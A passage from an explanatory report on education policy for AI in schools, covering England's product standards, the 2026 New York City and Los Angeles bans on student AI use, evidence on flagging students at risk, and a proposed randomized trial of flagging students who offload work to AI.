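Requests for a full answer are reasonable evidence that a student wanted one, but pasting is much weaker evidence because students also paste in their own drafts. The software also can't distinguish the target work from other tasks, so it may report a history student for having AI complete her bibliography. The Department sets no limit on how often a product may be wrong. Teachers should therefore use these reports to find exercises on which half the class gave up, and be more cautious about drawing conclusions about individual students.

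The standards are also a poor fit for some learners. Novices often learn well from complete worked examples, but under the standards, a product should withhold these by default except in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material. Teachers can still provide them.

There is little direct evidence that these rules will improve learning. The Department asks developers to publish a plan for how they will monitor and measure the product's effect on children's development, but it does not require a trial. Chounta notes a similar gap across Europe, where companies don't have to show that an AI tool benefits pupils' thinking before schools start using it. The standards also can do little about pupils using general chatbots on their own phones.

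### Bans in New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States went further in September 2026. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), New York City has banned students from using generative AI in school for the 2026–27 school year. The ban covers classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14) and affects nearly 600,000 students.

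High schools have more freedom. All their students get two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong, and up to 50,000 can take part in supervised pilots of five AI products, mostly for less than an hour a week. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* rules out using it for grading, monitoring behaviour or making decisions about students. A New York City public school therefore could not use AI to flag students for offloading, although England's standards say products should do something close to that.

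Los Angeles has restricted access to AI for students of all ages for the same year while it reviews how schools use AI and what safeguards they need, the district confirmed to K-12 Dive. The restriction applies to district-issued devices, Dale (2026) reports for the local news outlet LAist. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship.

Both districts have tried this before. According to Tech Policy Press, they blocked ChatGPT soon after its release but were moving towards allowing it by the summer of 2023.

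Mayor Zohran Mamdani argues that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" and says, "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school students, apart from research that AI companies paid for (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). There is little evidence for this age group. Most trials have taken place in universities, and a trial with nearly 7,000 American pupils aged about 11 to 14 found no overall gain. But pupils in Sierra Leone learned more when their teachers planned and led lessons with AI, so AI can help at least some schoolchildren.

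Caution also makes more sense for younger students because they have more basic skills left to learn. Pupils lose a year of benefit if their school waits a year to introduce a useful tool, but if it introduces a harmful one, some may miss practice that is hard to make up later. Strömberg and colleagues found that younger secondary students lost more, which supports this argument, though they studied AI use in general, not tools chosen by schools.

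The bans' main weakness is that they apply in the wrong place. In the ALEKS placement tests, students sped up suspiciously only when nobody was supervising them. Blocking AI on school devices doesn't stop students from using it on their phones at home, and it may also remove supervised use that could teach them better habits. New York's ban also covers the grades in which the ALEKS practice records showed the smallest shift. Enforcement is hard even within school, because companies are building AI into so many digital tools (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*).

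A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will study New York's ban and pilots and report in April 2027, before the school year ends. Because the ban started everywhere at once, there are no similar New York classes without it to use for comparison. The pilots could provide a better comparison. Any high school can apply for one, and if more apply than the city can take, it could select schools by lottery and give the same unaided tests to students at all the applicants, whether or not they were selected. The school system says only that it is developing "a limited evaluation plan".

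### Whether flagging students helps them learn

A flag for AI use is useful only if the school's response helps the student. Universities have used early-warning systems for years to predict which students will fail a course, and their experience is the closest guide to what a school might expect from flagging AI use.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, trained a model to predict which students would fail a university course in algorithms and programming, using data from the 2022 class, then applied it to the 2023 class. It ranked students well, with an AUC above 0.8. The researchers emailed students predicted to fail polite, practical advice based on their activity in the online course. Within two weeks, more than 30% of these students had visited learning activities they had previously ignored.

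That figure includes some students who would have visited anyway, perhaps because an assignment was due. To find out how many, the researchers would have had to email a random half of the flagged students and compare the two halves. The researchers also measured visits to the activities, not learning. Only about 9% of the flagged students answered the follow-up survey. Those who did were generally satisfied, and 60% of them wanted more frequent messages, which is less than 6% of all the flagged students.

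Dai and colleagues' review of earlier work is no more conclusive. Universities have tried phone calls, workshops and meetings with teachers. These take a lot of staff time, and the phone calls didn't lead to large improvements. Dai and colleagues also find that researchers have paid far more attention to predicting which students will struggle than to helping those students.

Older research on pupils who game tutoring software is slightly more encouraging. When a program gave these pupils extra exercises on the material they had skipped, those who got many exercises learned more than pupils who game the software usually do. Unlike an email about risk, the exercises followed directly from what the pupil had just done and replaced the missing practice.

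There seem to be no trials of whether flagging students who let AI do their work improves their learning, and schools that buy a flagging system have no comparison group to show whether it helps.

Teachers may also be misled by the results. Suppose a student knows 70% of the material but gets two out of five on a check through bad luck, and the teacher flags her. Her expected score on the next five-question check is 3.5 even if nobody helps her, so any response to the flag would seem to have worked.

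### A small trial of flagging

A group of teachers could test flagging fairly, using the history assignment as an example:

1. All students write the essay at home, then take a 20-minute unaided check in which they compare two new sources.
2. The teachers flag students whose essay was good but whose check was poor. They write the rule down beforehand and apply it to everyone.
3. Someone outside the classes randomly splits the flagged students in half. One half gets 15 minutes with a teacher, who asks how they wrote the essay and works through another comparison with them. The other half gets the usual lessons, and the same help once the trial is over.
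4. The teachers also offer the 15 minutes to a random half of the other students, or to a random sample if time is short. This keeps the help from marking anyone out, and shows whether unflagged students benefit too.
5. Everyone takes a new check two weeks later and another at the end of term. The markers don't know who was flagged or who got help.

The main result is the difference between the two halves of the flagged group. Both halves contain unlucky students who will do better next time, so luck should affect each half equally.

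The trial needs more students than one teacher has. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each half needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take 63 flagged students in each group, or 126 in all. In the earlier example, the screen and the check together flagged 21 students in a year group of 150. If this rule flagged a similar share, six year groups of that size would be enough, and a class of 30 would contribute about four flagged students. Adjusting for earlier marks would somewhat reduce the number of students needed.

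Testing whether flagged students gain more than unflagged ones takes about four times as many students as measuring the gain in the flagged group alone, so a first trial could give only a rough answer, though one still worth having. If the help does nothing for flagged students, the school should change the help before spending money on better detection. If it helps everyone about equally, the teachers can stop flagging and give all students the 15-minute sessions in turn.
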